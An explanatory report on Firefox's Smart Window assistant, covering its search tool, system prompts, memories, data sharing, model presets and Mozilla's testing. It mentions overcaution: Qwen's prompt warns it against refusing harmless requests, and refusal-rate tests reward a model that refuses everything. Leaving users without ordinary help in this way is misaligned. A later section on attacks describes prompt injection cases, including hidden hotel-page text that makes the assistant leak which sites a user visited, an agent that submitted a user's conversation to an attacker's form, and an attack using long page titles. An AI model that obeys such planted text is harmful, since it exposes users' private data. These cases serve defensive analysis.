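In Firefox 155, Mozilla merged the `run_search` tool into a new one, `search_the_web`, which sends its queries to Exa. According to Exa (2026), its service finds and ranks pages and extracts the most relevant passages from each.

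Firefox then gives these results to a second model, which Mozilla chooses. This model can read up to three of the pages in full, with a limit of 15 seconds for each. It returns an answer, a statement of whether it could answer the question, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The main model uses these to decide whether to answer in the chat or send the user to an ordinary search engine. So someone who picks Mistral Small 4 for chat may get a search answer that a different model drafted.

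The new design is clearly better for the parking question because the second model can open the hotel's own page, while the old tool read only a page of search results. Firefox also checks that the second model's reply has the right format and is not empty, but this check would not catch a wrong price. Mozilla's comments in the code describe the confidence score as calibrated, which would mean that answers scored at 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. But Firefox's search code takes the score from the model without adjusting it.

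### What else the prompt demands

The Qwen prompt is more than 2,000 words long, and much of it concerns how the assistant should present itself. The assistant must call itself Smart Window, built into Firefox by Mozilla. If a user asks which model it runs on, it must answer honestly that it is Qwen. Its reply about its model is therefore more trustworthy than its reply about its location, because the prompt includes the model's name but nothing about servers.

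Mozilla does not want the assistant to act as a companion or express emotions or opinions. The assistant is also not allowed to use tables, because the chat cannot display them. To compare two hotels, it has to write a separate list for each, which makes them harder to compare than a table would.

Advice that could seriously affect someone's health, legal position, finances or safety must begin with the sentence "This is not professional advice, but here's how to think about it." Minor safety tips, such as how to spot a scam email, do not need it. The March wording does not encourage users to consult a professional, although Mozilla's safety page says it does. Mozilla may have changed the wording since.

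The prompt also includes the help page's ban on acting for the user. The spring code limits the model more reliably, because it has no tool for clicking, buying or submitting forms. Even if the model generated an offer to book the Hotel Alder despite the prompt, it could not make the booking.

One of the tools added later lets the assistant close tabs. Mozilla's code requires Firefox to ask the user first if any of the tabs is pinned or currently on the screen, if the request would close every tab in the frontmost Smart Window, or if the chat already contains untrusted text, such as the contents of a web page. The model can also request confirmation. Otherwise, Firefox closes the tabs at once and lets the user undo it. A background tab with a half-written booking form could therefore close without warning if the user asked the assistant to close tabs at the start of a new chat.

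### How prompts differ between models

Mozilla's prompt for gpt-oss-120b, the OpenAI model behind the "Personal" option, starts almost the same way as its prompt for Qwen. Both give July 2024 as the knowledge cutoff. Some differences are trivial, such as the name the model must give when a user asks.

Others seem to correct particular weaknesses. Qwen must run a web search before giving advice that needs the disclaimer, while the matching passage for gpt-oss has no such rule. Qwen's prompt also has a long warning against refusing harmless requests. For example, Qwen must answer questions about Harry Potter and must not refuse a question about a game just because it contains a word like "rebellion". The safety rules for gpt-oss are shorter and have no such warning. Mozilla most likely found Qwen too cautious in testing, though the prompts do not give a reason.

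Two models in Smart Window can therefore behave differently because of their instructions as well as their training. If a reviewer finds that one model searches more often than another, Mozilla's prompts may be part of the reason. Mistral Small 4's behavior will also depend partly on its prompt, which needs to differ from the others at least in the line that names the model.

### How Firefox makes and uses memories

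Firefox creates memories separately from the chat. In Mozilla's code from the spring, this took three steps, each with its own prompts. The first wrote possible memories from the user's activity, the second removed duplicates, and the third filtered out sensitive ones. All three used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by default, whatever model the user had chosen for chat. According to Mozilla's help page, this happens on servers, which send the finished memories back to the user's computer for storage.

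The sensitivity filter runs on a server, so a sensitive detail may already have left the computer by the time the filter rejects it. Firefox seems to have an earlier safeguard too, because Mozilla's test files include one for blocking history entries whose titles contain certain words and another for a sensitive information detector. But a word list catches only the words someone thought to include, and a page about an illness may have a title that contains none of them.

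The chat model cannot save a memory, so the prompt bans replies such as "I'll remember this for you next time" and suggests telling users to write the information down themselves. This is accurate about the model but could mislead users about Firefox, which can create memories from chats. For example, the assistant might tell someone who mentions needing a wheelchair-accessible room that it can't save this, and they might later find it in their list of memories.

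When the user asks something new, Firefox has to select relevant memories. In the spring code, a model first classified the message, and Firefox could then add the memories that fit. A memory about traveling by car might be useful for the hotel question, but one about favorite recipes would not. The default classification model was Qwen, so this step also involved a server.

The `get_user_memories` tool returns every memory at once and is meant for direct questions such as "What do you know about me?" If the user has turned memories off for that message, Firefox blocks the call and tells the model to explain why. This is a stronger protection than an instruction in the prompt because it works even if the model calls the tool when it shouldn't.

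### What stays on the computer

The large models that write answers run on servers, but Firefox does much of the work on the user's computer. It searches the browsing history, extracts text from pages, carries out tool calls, and stores chats and memories locally. A small model on the computer also suggests tab groups. According to Mozilla's code, this model receives no text except tab titles, so it may work less well for a tab called "Home" or "Untitled".

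Firefox downloads each of these small models when a feature first needs it and keeps a copy for later. The models come from Mozilla's own collection or from approved accounts on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They run in the inference process, which has few permissions and is separate from the rest of the browser because models can use a lot of memory.

The 4 GB memory requirement comes from these small models. History search may be worse on computers with less memory because comparing meanings requires an embedding model on the computer. The loss of personalized answers suggests that Firefox now also selects memories at least partly on the computer, which would be a change from the spring.

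The results of a local search can still leave the user's device. For the hotel question, Firefox searches the user's history without uploading it, then sends the model the titles and addresses of the three hotel pages, followed by the text of the two it could read. It sends all of this again if the user asks another question in the same chat.

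## Who sees the user's data, and how is the assistant protected against misuse?

Smart Window keeps chats and memories on the user's computer, but the text of each request passes through Mozilla to the company that runs the model, unless the user connects a custom model. Some search queries also go to Exa. The table lists who handles each kind of data and how long Mozilla says it stays on servers.

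| Data | Storage | Who processes it | Retention on servers | Where to find this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | User's device | Mozilla, model provider | None, unless the user shares a chat log | Privacy notice, main help page |
| Page text and history results | History stays on the device | Mozilla, model provider | None | Main help page |
| Activity used to create memories | User's device | Mozilla's server | None after processing | Memories help page |
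| Finished memories | User's device, for a limited period | Mozilla and the model provider, when relevant to a chat | None | Privacy notice |
| Approximate location | Browser's working memory | Mozilla, and the model provider if it is in the prompt | No separate figure | Source code, privacy notice |
| Account details | Mozilla | Mozilla | Covered by a separate accounts notice | Privacy notice |
| Usage statistics | Mozilla | Mozilla | No figure | Source code, privacy notice |
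| Web search queries | No figure for Exa | Mozilla, Exa | No figure for Exa | Privacy notice, main help page |

The model provider is not always the company that made the model, as with the Qwen request that ran on Google's cloud.

When the assistant searches a user's browsing history, it may open matching pages in the background and add relevant parts of them to the prompt, according to Mozilla's privacy notice. These pages load with credentials, according to a comment in Mozilla's spring code, so websites treat the browser as signed in. If the matching page is an order confirmation or a patient portal, the added text could include personal details that only the account holder can see.

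According to the help page, Smart Window cannot access passwords, payment information or unread emails. This is plausible for data saved in the browser, because none of the spring tools reads it. It is less convincing for text on a web page, because the page-reading code accepts any ordinary web address and makes no exception for banks or webmail. A user who asks about a bank statement in an open tab should expect the provider to receive the figures. Users can keep a page out of history searches only by deleting it from their history or bookmarks.

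### What the Mozilla proxy hides

The Mozilla proxy hides the user's IP address and any unique identifier of the browser or computer from the provider. An IP address is the number a server uses to send data back to a particular connection, and it can reveal roughly where someone is. The provider sees Mozilla's address instead, so requests from all users seem to come from the same place.

The proxy does not hide personal details in the text. Someone who wants help with a letter may paste in their name and home address. Mozilla's spring code also adds the current page's URL, the browser's language and the user's time zone to the prompt, and a URL can contain a username. Several memories together could narrow down who the user is, even if each is harmless alone.

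Mozilla's safety page says that the AI service "cannot directly identify you or your location". The service can still learn the location indirectly, because the privacy notice allows the assistant to infer it and add it to a prompt when a question seems to depend on it. This approximate location includes the city, so the provider can learn the user's city without seeing their IP address. Firefox never writes the location to the browser's settings.

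Mozilla can see more than the provider. Each request reaches Mozilla's proxy server with the user's account credential, and the server must be able to read the text to translate it into the provider's format. The proxy therefore protects users from the provider, but they still have to trust Mozilla.

Mozilla sends queries to Exa without personal identifiers that link them to the user. This is more private than the spring design, in which Firefox loaded the search engine's page in the user's own tab and so revealed the user's IP address to the search engine. But a query can itself be revealing, for example if it is about a rare illness, and neither the privacy notice nor the help page states how long Exa keeps queries. The privacy notice refers only to a "search index partner" without naming Exa. The help page names Exa, but its promise about storage covers only Mozilla and AI model providers.

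### Who keeps the chats?

Mozilla and Mistral describe the storage of chats in different ways:

- Mozilla's main help page: "Chat data is not stored by Mozilla or by AI model providers".
- Mozilla's privacy notice: "Mozilla never retains chat logs without your permission."
- Mozilla's safety page: no collection or storage "for training or human review unless you opt in".
- Mistral's announcement of 16 September: conversations "aren't saved on Mozilla's servers by default".

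The help page has the strongest wording, which is too strong because Mozilla can receive chats through feedback. Users can send Mozilla feedback about an answer, and the privacy notice allows them to include chat logs for people to review. Mozilla's public development record for the feature shows that developers added the chat log and technical information about Firefox to the feedback data. Mozilla then has a copy of the chat, and the notice gives no deadline for deleting it.

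The privacy notice suggests that Mozilla keeps a chat only if the user agrees to share it. Mistral's phrase "by default" seems to refer to this exception, not to a hidden setting that lets Mozilla save everyone's chats. This makes Mistral's wording more accurate than the help page's, though less reassuring.

Model providers receive the conversation history, because Firefox sends the earlier messages again with each new question. Another Mozilla help page, *Model choices in Smart Window*, gives the answer "No" to the question of whether the history goes to providers, but its explanation states only that they do not keep it.

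If the documents conflict, users should rely on the privacy notice, which they must accept along with the terms of use before turning on Smart Window. Mozilla's terms, dated 21 April 2026, include a "perpetual, irrevocable, worldwide license" to use and share what people type, but only as far as Mozilla needs to in order to answer the query. The license does not allow Mozilla to publish someone's chats or use them to train a model. Mozilla can change the notice, and promises to announce substantive changes prominently, for example with a message in the browser.

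### What zero data retention means

In a joint announcement, Mistral and Mozilla state that "partners like Mistral agree to zero data retention". Under such an agreement, the provider does not keep the user's text after producing an answer, but the text must still be on its servers while the model processes it.

This is a promise between companies, not a technical barrier. A provider could break it and keep a copy, and the user would see no sign of it. Mistral itself has made the promise publicly. For the other models, the evidence is Mozilla's statement that every provider follows the same rules.

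Neither Mozilla nor Mistral mentions an outside audit of these promises. Their public statements also leave out details an auditor would need, such as whether a provider may keep a chat to investigate abuse or comply with a court order. Outsiders can read Firefox's source code to check what the browser sends, but they can't use it to check what a provider deletes. The promises are still worth having because a company that breaks a contract risks being sued and losing a customer.

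### Some chats go to a model for grading

Mozilla collects statistics about how people use Smart Window. Its definitions of these statistics include an event that Firefox records whenever a user submits a chat message. The event contains a random conversation ID and Firefox's guess about what the user wanted.

In Mozilla's code from June 2026, Firefox selects some chats at random and can also select chats that reach a certain length. It sends the whole conversation to a model that Mozilla has chosen, with instructions to grade it. The names in the code suggest that the grades cover whether the chat was successful and what kind of conversation it was. The model has to pick from a fixed list of labels, and Firefox replaces anything else with "unknown". Firefox then sends Mozilla the labels, the chat's ID and the name of the model the user was chatting with.

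Firefox can also grade a saved chat later. Mozilla's scheduler runs this job at most once every 24 hours, and it is still in a newer version of the source code. Mozilla uses Remote Settings to set the share of chats to grade, so the code does not show how many people this affects.

This seems to fit the wording of Mozilla's promises, because the statistics contain labels rather than the text of the chat, and no person reads the chat. But someone who chose Mistral Small 4 may not expect Firefox to send a finished conversation to a different model. The privacy notice mentions processing "content" to improve the product but doesn't describe this grading. Neither of the two code files includes a step that asks the user for permission, although another part of Firefox may check the user's settings before running them.

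### The history behind the memories

Memories involve the largest transfer of browsing data. According to Mozilla's help page from May, Firefox may create the first memories from up to 60 days of browsing or 3,000 items, whichever limit it reaches first. It sends this activity to a Mozilla server for processing. Firefox can update the memories after the user visits 30 new pages or sends 10 new messages.

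The page is confusing about who can see the user's activity. It says the data "is not accessible to Mozilla", but the next paragraph says Mozilla's servers briefly process it. The first statement makes sense only for memories already on the user's device.

People's browsing activity very probably went to Google's servers too. The spring code used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to create memories, and Google does not let others download that model's weights. The privacy notice's section on creating memories mentions only a Mozilla server, and the notice describes outside models only in its section on the assistant. Mozilla should name any other company that processes people's browsing history at this step.

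The help page also covers the use of old history, which OMG! Ubuntu complained about. Two months after Mozilla promised to use only activity from after a person opts in, the page still described using up to 60 days of earlier browsing. Mozilla had by then disclosed the practice but not stopped it.

Mozilla promises not to sell users' data to advertisers and has filters to help prevent memories about health, finance and legal matters. Deleting history and chats does not delete the memories that came from them. Turning off learning does not delete existing memories either, and the assistant keeps using them.

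The legal basis for processing users' data matters more now that Smart Window is available in France. EU law allows some processing without consent if a company has a "legitimate interest" that the person's rights do not outweigh. Under the privacy notice, the legal basis for memories is consent when a user asks Smart Window to remember something, and legitimate interest otherwise. But according to the help page, users cannot ask for a specific memory. Most memories must therefore depend on legitimate interest, unless the setup choices count as consent. Pre-ticked boxes do not count as consent under EU law. It's FOSS found two during setup in May, before the French launch, so the setup in France may be different.

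Techlore, which covers privacy, was more positive. Its article praised Smart Window because it "stores context locally" and does not sync that context to Mozilla's servers. Both points are correct, and local storage protects old chats from a breach at Mozilla. But the article does not discuss server processing, which requires the text of each new request to leave the computer.

### What a custom model changes

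If the user connects a custom model, Firefox sends requests directly to it instead of through Mozilla's server. The effect on privacy depends on where the model runs. Mozilla's *Custom Models in Smart Window* gives examples of both remote and local models.

The proxy does not protect users who choose a remote service such as OpenRouter. The service can see their IP address and can link each request to an account, because users must supply a key from that account. The service's own terms and privacy notice apply instead of Mozilla's agreements with providers.

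A model on the user's own computer gives the best privacy because it can answer without sending the question or the page text off the device. Web searches still have to leave the device.

### How a web page can attack the assistant

A model receives the user's question, Mozilla's instructions and the text of web pages as one sequence of tokens. It is trained to follow instructions but has no completely reliable way to identify their source. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, by putting an instruction in a web page, perhaps in white letters on a white background, for someone's assistant to read.

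Suppose the page for the Hotel Birch contains hidden text telling the model to open the attacker's website, with the names of the other hotels added to the end of the address. Firefox would send that address to the attacker's server when it requested the page. The attacker would then know which hotels the user had looked at, even if the attacker's page was blank.

Running the model locally would not prevent indirect prompt injection. Brave's *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI* argues that a model is equally vulnerable on a remote server and on the user's device, because in both cases instructions and outside text share one context. Brave makes a competing browser, but its argument follows from how language models work.

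One of Brave's examples was Tabstack, another Mozilla product. Tabstack's *Hardening AI Web Agents* describes an attack in which an AI agent went to an outside website, copied the user's conversation into a form and submitted it. The agent's recorded reasoning showed that it had treated the attacker's steps as a normal part of its task. Tabstack's developers changed its design but conceded that nobody can guarantee a model is completely immune. Smart Window's chat assistant is a harder target because it cannot submit forms, although it can still read private pages and request new ones.

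### How Firefox limits the damage

Mozilla's main defense is to restrict what the assistant can do after it has read both private data and untrusted text. Mozilla's code from the spring marks each chat that contains private data, untrusted text or both, and no later step can remove a mark. A list of tabs or history results counts as private. The text of a web page counts as both private and untrusted, since it may contain personal details as well as an attacker's instructions.

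When a chat has both marks, Mozilla's page-reading code blocks any new address that the model requests. Firefox can still read a page that is already open in a Smart Window, because this sends nothing to a website, and it can still load a page that the user has added with @. In the Hotel Birch attack, the attacker's page would be neither already open nor added by the user, so Firefox would block it.

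This protection makes the assistant less useful. Firefox can read the three hotel pages together because the chat contains no untrusted text until it has finished reading them. If the user then asks about a fourth hotel from last week, the spring code blocks that page unless the user opens it or adds it with @. A user who doesn't know this rule would probably think the assistant is broken.

Mozilla's code cuts page titles to 100 characters and adds the words "(Untrusted webpage data)", and the system prompt includes instructions on how the model should treat such text. Mozilla chose 100 characters because 95% of the titles in one sample browsing database were no longer than that. A shortened title does not cause Firefox to mark a chat as untrusted, since almost every chat would then be marked. A short command can still fit in 100 characters, and according to a comment in the code, these precautions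 reduce the danger but do not remove it.

Long page titles made an attack on Firefox's older chatbot sidebar possible. According to CyberInsider, the attacker hid instructions in a long title, of which the browser tab displayed only part. Firefox put the attacker's text into a prompt on the user's behalf, so the chatbot treated it as trusted input. The security company ERNW (2026) reported the problem to Mozilla on 20 October 2025 and published it on 16 June 2026. Mozilla acknowledged the report within a day and later limited the length of titles, but did not mention the fix in its discussion with ERNW. ERNW judged that a successful attack was now unlikely, although the sidebar still put outside text into the user's prompt.

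In a public discussion of an older AI summary feature, a Mozilla developer wrote that sanitizing text "does not solve prompt injection". The developers changed that feature to load pages without the user's logged-in session, so that an attacker would have less to steal. But Smart Window's spring code loads pages with the user's credentials, which makes the block on new addresses more important.

Mozilla also has a second layer of checks. A Mozilla policy file from April limits page reading to addresses the user has made available, such as the current page and tabs added with @. This is stricter than the page-reading code, which also allows pages from the history, and it is unclear from the files how the two rules work together. According to Mozilla's overview of this security layer, an emergency switch can turn off all its checks, but they should stay on in the public version.

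These checks don't stop a page from influencing the answer. A shop could hide an instruction on its page to recommend its headphones, and the assistant might do so without requesting any new page, which would leave Firefox nothing to block. Users who ask for shopping advice should check the reasons for a recommendation against the pages.

### What the safety tests leave out

Mozilla evaluates every model for safety before offering it in Smart Window, so Mistral Small 4 should have gone through this process. Mozilla's help pages do not give the scores from its refusal tests, the number of prompts used, or the result a model needs to pass.

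Refusal rates are useful but easy to misread, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Mozilla's instructions to Qwen show that refusing harmless questions was a concern. A good evaluation would also include harmless questions about sensitive subjects and report how often the model answered them.

Mozilla does not normally keep Smart Window chats, so it cannot search old conversations for the illegal and harmful use that the terms prohibit. It has to rely mostly on the model refusing such requests when users make them. Mozilla acknowledges that no safeguard can completely prevent harmful answers.

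Counting refusals also does not measure resistance to prompt injection, where the harmful instruction comes from a web page and the user's request may be innocent. OpenAI calls resistance to such attacks "a hard, open problem". Anthropic reported that attacks on its own browser extension succeeded 1% of the time with Claude Opus 4.5, an older model. The attacker in that test could adapt its methods and had 100 attempts in each environment. Anthropic still considered 1% a meaningful risk. Mozilla's safety page lists its defenses against prompt injection but gives no comparable figure for Smart Window.

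## Which models can a user choose, and how does Mozilla select them?

Smart Window offers three preset models, each with a label that describes its answers, and a Custom option for people who want to connect their own. The models behind two of the three labels changed between May and September 2026.

| Period | Label | Model | Maker | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Fast | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Google | Closed |
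| May 2026 | Flexible | Qwen3-235B-A22B | Alibaba | Open |
| May 2026 | Personalized | gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | Open |
| Since September 2026 | Fast | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Google | Closed |
| Since September 2026 | Flexible | Qwen3-235B-A22B | Alibaba | Open |
| Since September 2026 | Personalized | Mistral Small 4 | Mistral | Open |

The May list comes from Mozilla's help page on model choices. Google's newer model arrived before Mistral's. Mozilla planned the Gemini upgrade for Firefox 152 in *Update "Model choices in Smart Window" sumo article*, one of the public tickets its developers use to track changes. Nobody has reported a change to the Qwen model.

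### What Mistral Small 4 replaced

Rudra reported on 18 September that Mistral Small 4 had replaced OpenAI's model as the Personalized preset. In the same article, Rudra calls Mistral an additional pick and says the other models are still available. Both accounts can be true if "the other models" means Gemini and Qwen, in which case there are still three presets and OpenAI's is gone.

This is the most likely reading, but it depends on one news report. Mozilla (2026) does not mention removing anything in its announcement of the partnership. It describes Mistral Small 4 as a new model for Smart Window and promises that Firefox users can still choose from "a multitude of other AI models". Smart Window has only two other presets, so the phrase is defensible only if it includes custom models or the four chatbots in Firefox's sidebar, which are a separate feature.

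The swap kept the number of open-weight presets at two out of three, since Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4* describes the new model as open-weight too. In May, two of the presets' makers were American and one was Chinese, whereas now there is one each from the United States, China and France.

Mozilla has not explained why it removed OpenAI's model rather than another. In April, a tester filed a bug report, Mozilla's *The GPT Ai model keeps getting stuck in infinite loading* (2026), about a failure that occurred after random requests, such as a question about a review on the games site IGN. The report does not connect this fault to the model's removal.

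Mozilla had chosen Mistral well before the announcement of 16 September. According to Mozilla's *Update "Model choices in Smart Window" sumo article for Fx155*, the revised help page was due on 1 September, and a contributor had translated it into French by 10 August. There seem to be no reports of further changes to the presets since then.

### What the labels mean

Mozilla recommends Fast for quick, short answers, Flexible for a mix of simple and complex tasks, and Personalized for answers that draw more on what Smart Window knows about the user. The labels describe tendencies, and any of the models can do most tasks.

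Mozilla chose the labels by comparing the models. It found that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite produced shorter answers and more tokens per second than the other two. These effects multiply, so a model that generates half as many tokens at twice the speed would finish in a quarter of the time.

The Personalized label is harder to interpret because all three models can use memories if the user has turned them on. Mozilla's May help page, however, recommended gpt-oss-120b to people who wanted personalized answers more often. More frequent personalization is not always better, because some memories are irrelevant to the question.

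It is also unclear whether the label fits Mistral Small 4. Mozilla says in its announcement that it evaluated the model's performance in Smart Window, including in several languages, but does not mention personalization. Mistral's model may use memories as often as OpenAI's did, or Mozilla may have kept the label when it changed the model.

The setup screen in May shortened this label to "Personal". Mozilla applies the same data rules to every preset, so "Personal" does not mean "private".

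Users can change models as often as they like in Firefox's settings, under AI controls, then Smart Window settings, then Assistant model. They can customize the presets only through memories.

The settings screen did not fully identify the models at first. Windows Report's *Firefox Nightly Smart Window exposes real AI models* described an early test version that listed Google's model only as "gemini-flash-lite", a name that fits several generations of it. Mozilla planned to add the full name and the maker in *Update Settings > Assistant model strings*, a ticket it completed for Firefox 151. These details help users look up a model's specifications or avoid a particular company.

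Before Firefox 149, the choice a user made during setup had "no impact on the actual model being used", a developer wrote in Mozilla's *Integrate modelChoice into smart/ai window model selection logic*. People who compared the options in an earlier test version may have been using the same model each time.

### The default, and what happens when a model goes

In the spring code, Firefox numbers the options 0 (Custom), 1 (Fast), 2 (Flexible) and 3 (Personalized). Mozilla's model records mark Qwen, the Flexible model, as the default for chat. Mozilla also recommends Flexible on its help page to people with no preference. Firefox asks everyone to pick a model during setup, so the chat default should matter mainly when it cannot find a record for the user's choice.

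Qwen may no longer be the default. Mozilla wrote in September that it can "integrate and recommend Mistral without removing user choice", and recommending Mistral could mean making it the default. But neither Mozilla's announcement nor Rudra's report describes Mistral Small 4 as the default.

Mozilla's test code from April shows that Firefox saves the number of the user's choice, not the name of the model. If Mozilla puts a new model under number 3, everyone who had picked number 3 gets the new model without choosing again. The Gemini upgrade seems to have worked this way, because the ticket's testing instructions were only to open the settings and look for the new name.

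That is convenient when the new model comes from the same company, but less welcome when it comes from a different one. If Mistral Small 4 was given the previous model's number as well as its label, someone who had deliberately chosen OpenAI in May would have been sending their questions to Mistral in September, and might not have noticed unless they opened the settings or read the news.

Mozilla reserves the right to remove a model at any time. If it removed a model's record without adding a replacement, the spring code would fall back on the default for chat. The settings could then be misleading, because Firefox also has a built-in list of model names. In one of Mozilla's tests, the server supplies a record for only one of the presets, but Firefox still returns the names of all three.

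### Connecting a custom model

A custom model can run on a remote service or on the user's own computer. In Mozilla's instructions, the example of a remote service is OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models through one account. The local examples are Lemonade Server and Ollama, two programs that download and run models.

To use OpenRouter, the user creates an account, generates an API key and copies the ID of a model. An API key is a secret code that identifies the account to charge, although some models on OpenRouter are free. To use a local model, the user installs one of the programs and downloads a model with it.

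The remaining steps are the same for both. Under Assistant model in Firefox's settings, the user selects "Custom: Use your own LLM" (large language model), fills in three fields, clicks Save and opens a Smart Window. The endpoint is the address Firefox sends its requests to.

| Field | OpenRouter | Ollama |
|---|---|---|
| Model name | The model's ID, such as `z-ai/glm-4.5-air:free` | The downloaded model's name, such as `qwen3.5:4b` |
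| Model endpoint | OpenRouter's address for requests | A "localhost" address, meaning this computer |
| API key | The key from the user's account | None |

For Lemonade Server, Mozilla also tells users to increase the model's context size, the number of tokens it can handle at once, to 8,192. This is enough for a question about one page but may be too small for comparing several. Qwen's system prompt has more than 2,000 words, or roughly 2,700 tokens, and Firefox can add about 10,000 characters, or roughly 2,500 tokens, from each page. If a custom model gets a prompt of similar length, three full pages bring the total to about 10,200 tokens, before counting the question or the answer. A user comparing three shops would then need a higher limit and a computer with enough memory for it.

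Mozilla warns that Smart Window may not work as expected with a custom model, and testers have reported problems in *Smart Window Beta Feedback*, a thread that laustin, a Mozilla employee, started on the company's forum. On 13 August, the user Ying_ck reported that a test version of Firefox 156 still tried to use Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which Ying_ck's own service did not offer. Ying_ck also reported that it automatically used Mistral for searches, often with long waits.

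This is only one person's report about an unfinished version, but it fits the newer search design, in which a model that Mozilla chooses drafts the answer. It matters to anyone who connects a local model for privacy, because some requests may still go to a company's servers. Ying_ck asked for separate switches for these functions.

Another user, olad32, found while testing a custom model in September that Firefox put the current time in the system prompt, down to the second. Many providers charge less, or respond faster, when a request begins with the same text as an earlier one, because they can reuse their work on that text. A time that changes with every request prevents them from reusing work on anything that comes after it. olad32 suggested leaving out the minutes and seconds.

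Firefox also had no setting for reasoning level. Some models can generate extra text to work through a problem before they answer, which helps with hard questions but takes longer and costs more. A user who connected such a model to Smart Window could not set it to reason longer about a complicated comparison than about a simple definition.

Custom models therefore best suit people who already know how to run one. They are also the only way to keep using a model that Mozilla has dropped. For example, gpt-oss-120b has open weights, so people who used the preset could connect to the model through any compatible service that offers it, but they would lose the protection of Mozilla's proxy.

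### How Mozilla evaluates the presets

Mozilla's help page lists four things it considers before adding a model:

- how well the model does common browsing tasks, such as summarizing a page, answering questions about it and comparing products;
- how it handles sensitive or harmful content;
- how it compares with the other models, which is how Mozilla arrives at the labels;
- how much it costs to run, which also affects the daily limit on chats.

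Mozilla runs its own tests because public benchmarks do not measure how a model behaves inside Firefox. For example, a model that is excellent at mathematics may still search the web when the answer is in an open tab.

The help page does not describe how the tests work, but Mozilla's *Under the hood* explains more fully how the company chose the model for an earlier product, Shake to Summarize. This Firefox feature for the iPhone summarizes a web page when the user shakes the phone. Mozilla wrote that the selection process helped guide its later choices, including those for Smart Window.

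Mozilla began that project in early 2025 with five candidates: Mistral Nemo, Mistral Small, Jamba 1.5 Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model summarized the same set of web pages. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored every summary on coherence, faithfulness to the page, coverage of the most important points, and writing quality. Mozilla averaged the four scores.

Mozilla used a model as the judge because the standard automatic measures, BLEU and ROUGE, count how many words a summary shares with a reference text, so a good summary that uses different words can score badly. A model can recognize a paraphrase, though it can also make mistakes.

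The averaging is a weakness. If the judge scores out of five, a summary that gets 5 for coherence, relevance and writing but 1 for accuracy averages 4, the same as a summary that gets 4 for everything. Most readers would want the second one, because the first has serious errors.

Gemini scored highest for quality, followed by Llama and Mistral Small. The three were about equal on pages of up to 2,000 tokens, roughly the length of an average web page, but differed more on longer ones. Partly for that reason, Mozilla decided not to summarize pages above 5,000 tokens. Gemini and Mistral Small were the fastest to start and finish an answer.

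Price made the biggest difference. Mozilla listed these rates on Google's cloud service as of November 2025:

| Model | Per million input tokens | Per million output tokens | One million summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | $0.10 | $0.30 | $260 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $0.35 | $1.15 | $930 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $0.30 | $2.50 | $1,100 |

The last column applies Mozilla's rates to a 2,000-token page and a 200-token summary, excluding the prompt. On that basis, Mistral Small cost less than a quarter as much as Gemini. The comparison is slightly unfair to Google because Mozilla had tested the quality of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was no longer on sale.

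Mozilla also preferred open models where possible, which counted against Gemini. It chose Mistral Small, an older model than Mistral Small 4, and released the feature in September 2025.

The method was sensible for summaries, but it gave each model one page and asked for one summary. It didn't test whether a model can decide when to search the browsing history, read several pages and keep track of a conversation, all of which Smart Window requires. Mozilla says it also tests product comparisons for Smart Window, but doesn't explain how.

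### The automated tests in Firefox's code

Some of Mozilla's tests for Smart Window are public. Mozilla's code from April 2026 includes a test for gpt-oss-120b that sends a message through the Mozilla proxy, collects the model's reply and uses another model to check whether the reply is appropriate. The test calls a shared function that takes the model's name, so developers could easily write the same test for Mistral Small 4.

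The April code marks this test to be skipped, so Firefox's normal automated testing did not run it, though developers may have run it by hand. The test's settings also turn off alerts, so a bad score would not have triggered a warning. The code shows that Mozilla built a tool for checking answers, but not how often anyone used it or how well the model performed.

Many of the other tests in Firefox's code check the browser rather than the model. One uses made-up records to confirm that choice 1 returns the name of Google's model, so it would pass even if all of that model's answers were wrong.

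Mozilla probably learns more from the real chats that Firefox selects for grading, because the grades show which models tend to do well. But the comparison could be skewed because people choose their own models. If people with harder questions tend to choose Flexible, Qwen could get lower grades than Gemini even if it is just as good.

### How much choice is this?

Mozilla names the models, links to their specifications, and uses its prompt viewer to show the instructions it gives them. The help page gives no scores, test questions or pass marks, and does not name the models Mozilla rejected. Mozilla advises users to try each preset, which is reasonable, but one question per model is not enough to compare them because answers vary partly by chance.

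A short list means less work for Mozilla, because every model needs its own tests and often its own corrections in the prompt. It also makes choosing easier, since most people would struggle to pick from twenty technical names. Mozilla's *AI on your terms* argues that having a single AI model in a browser can restrict flexibility and concentrate data sharing. Offering three models from three companies addresses that concern.

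Other companies without a leading model of their own offer more models. In the spring of 2026, DuckDuckGo's *What AI chat models are available?* listed six free models from four makers in its chat service, Duck.ai, including gpt-oss-120b and an older Mistral Small. Paying subscribers got larger models. Offering more models may be easier for DuckDuckGo, because a chat service does not have to make each one work with a browser's tabs and history. Its list includes models from Anthropic and Meta, neither of which has a preset in Smart Window.

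The user's choice of model in Smart Window applies to chat, but apparently not to form filling, page alerts or some web searches. *What's new in Smart Window*, a post by Mozilla employee bkidane, tells users more broadly that their request goes to "whichever model provider you picked". Choosing a model also doesn't determine whose servers run it.

For ordinary chat, though, users can choose between models and switch at no cost. They can choose based on speed, open weights or the maker's home country. Those who want the most accurate model have little information to guide them, and test results for the existing three would help them more than a fourth preset.

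## What is Mistral Small 4, and why did Mozilla pick it?

Mistral Small 4 is a general-purpose language model that Mistral released on 16 March 2026, six months before it came to Smart Window. According to Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (2026), it combines the abilities of three earlier Mistral model lines: Magistral for solving hard problems, Pixtral for reading images and Devstral for writing code.

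Despite its name, Mistral Small 4 has 119 billion parameters, and the developer Simon Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Mistral Small 4* that its files total 242 GB. But it needs little computing for each token, which helps keep it fast and cheap to run.

### How a mixture of experts works

Mistral Small 4 is a mixture of experts, which means that most of its network consists of separate blocks, called experts, and it uses only four of its 128 experts for each token. A conventional language model uses nearly all its parameters for every token. In a mixture of experts, a small component called the router scores the experts for the current token, picks the highest-scoring ones and blends their outputs, usually giving more weight to the higher scores.

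Nobody assigns the experts subjects such as cooking or law, despite their name. The router and the experts develop together during training, and two neighboring words in a sentence about hotels may go to different experts.

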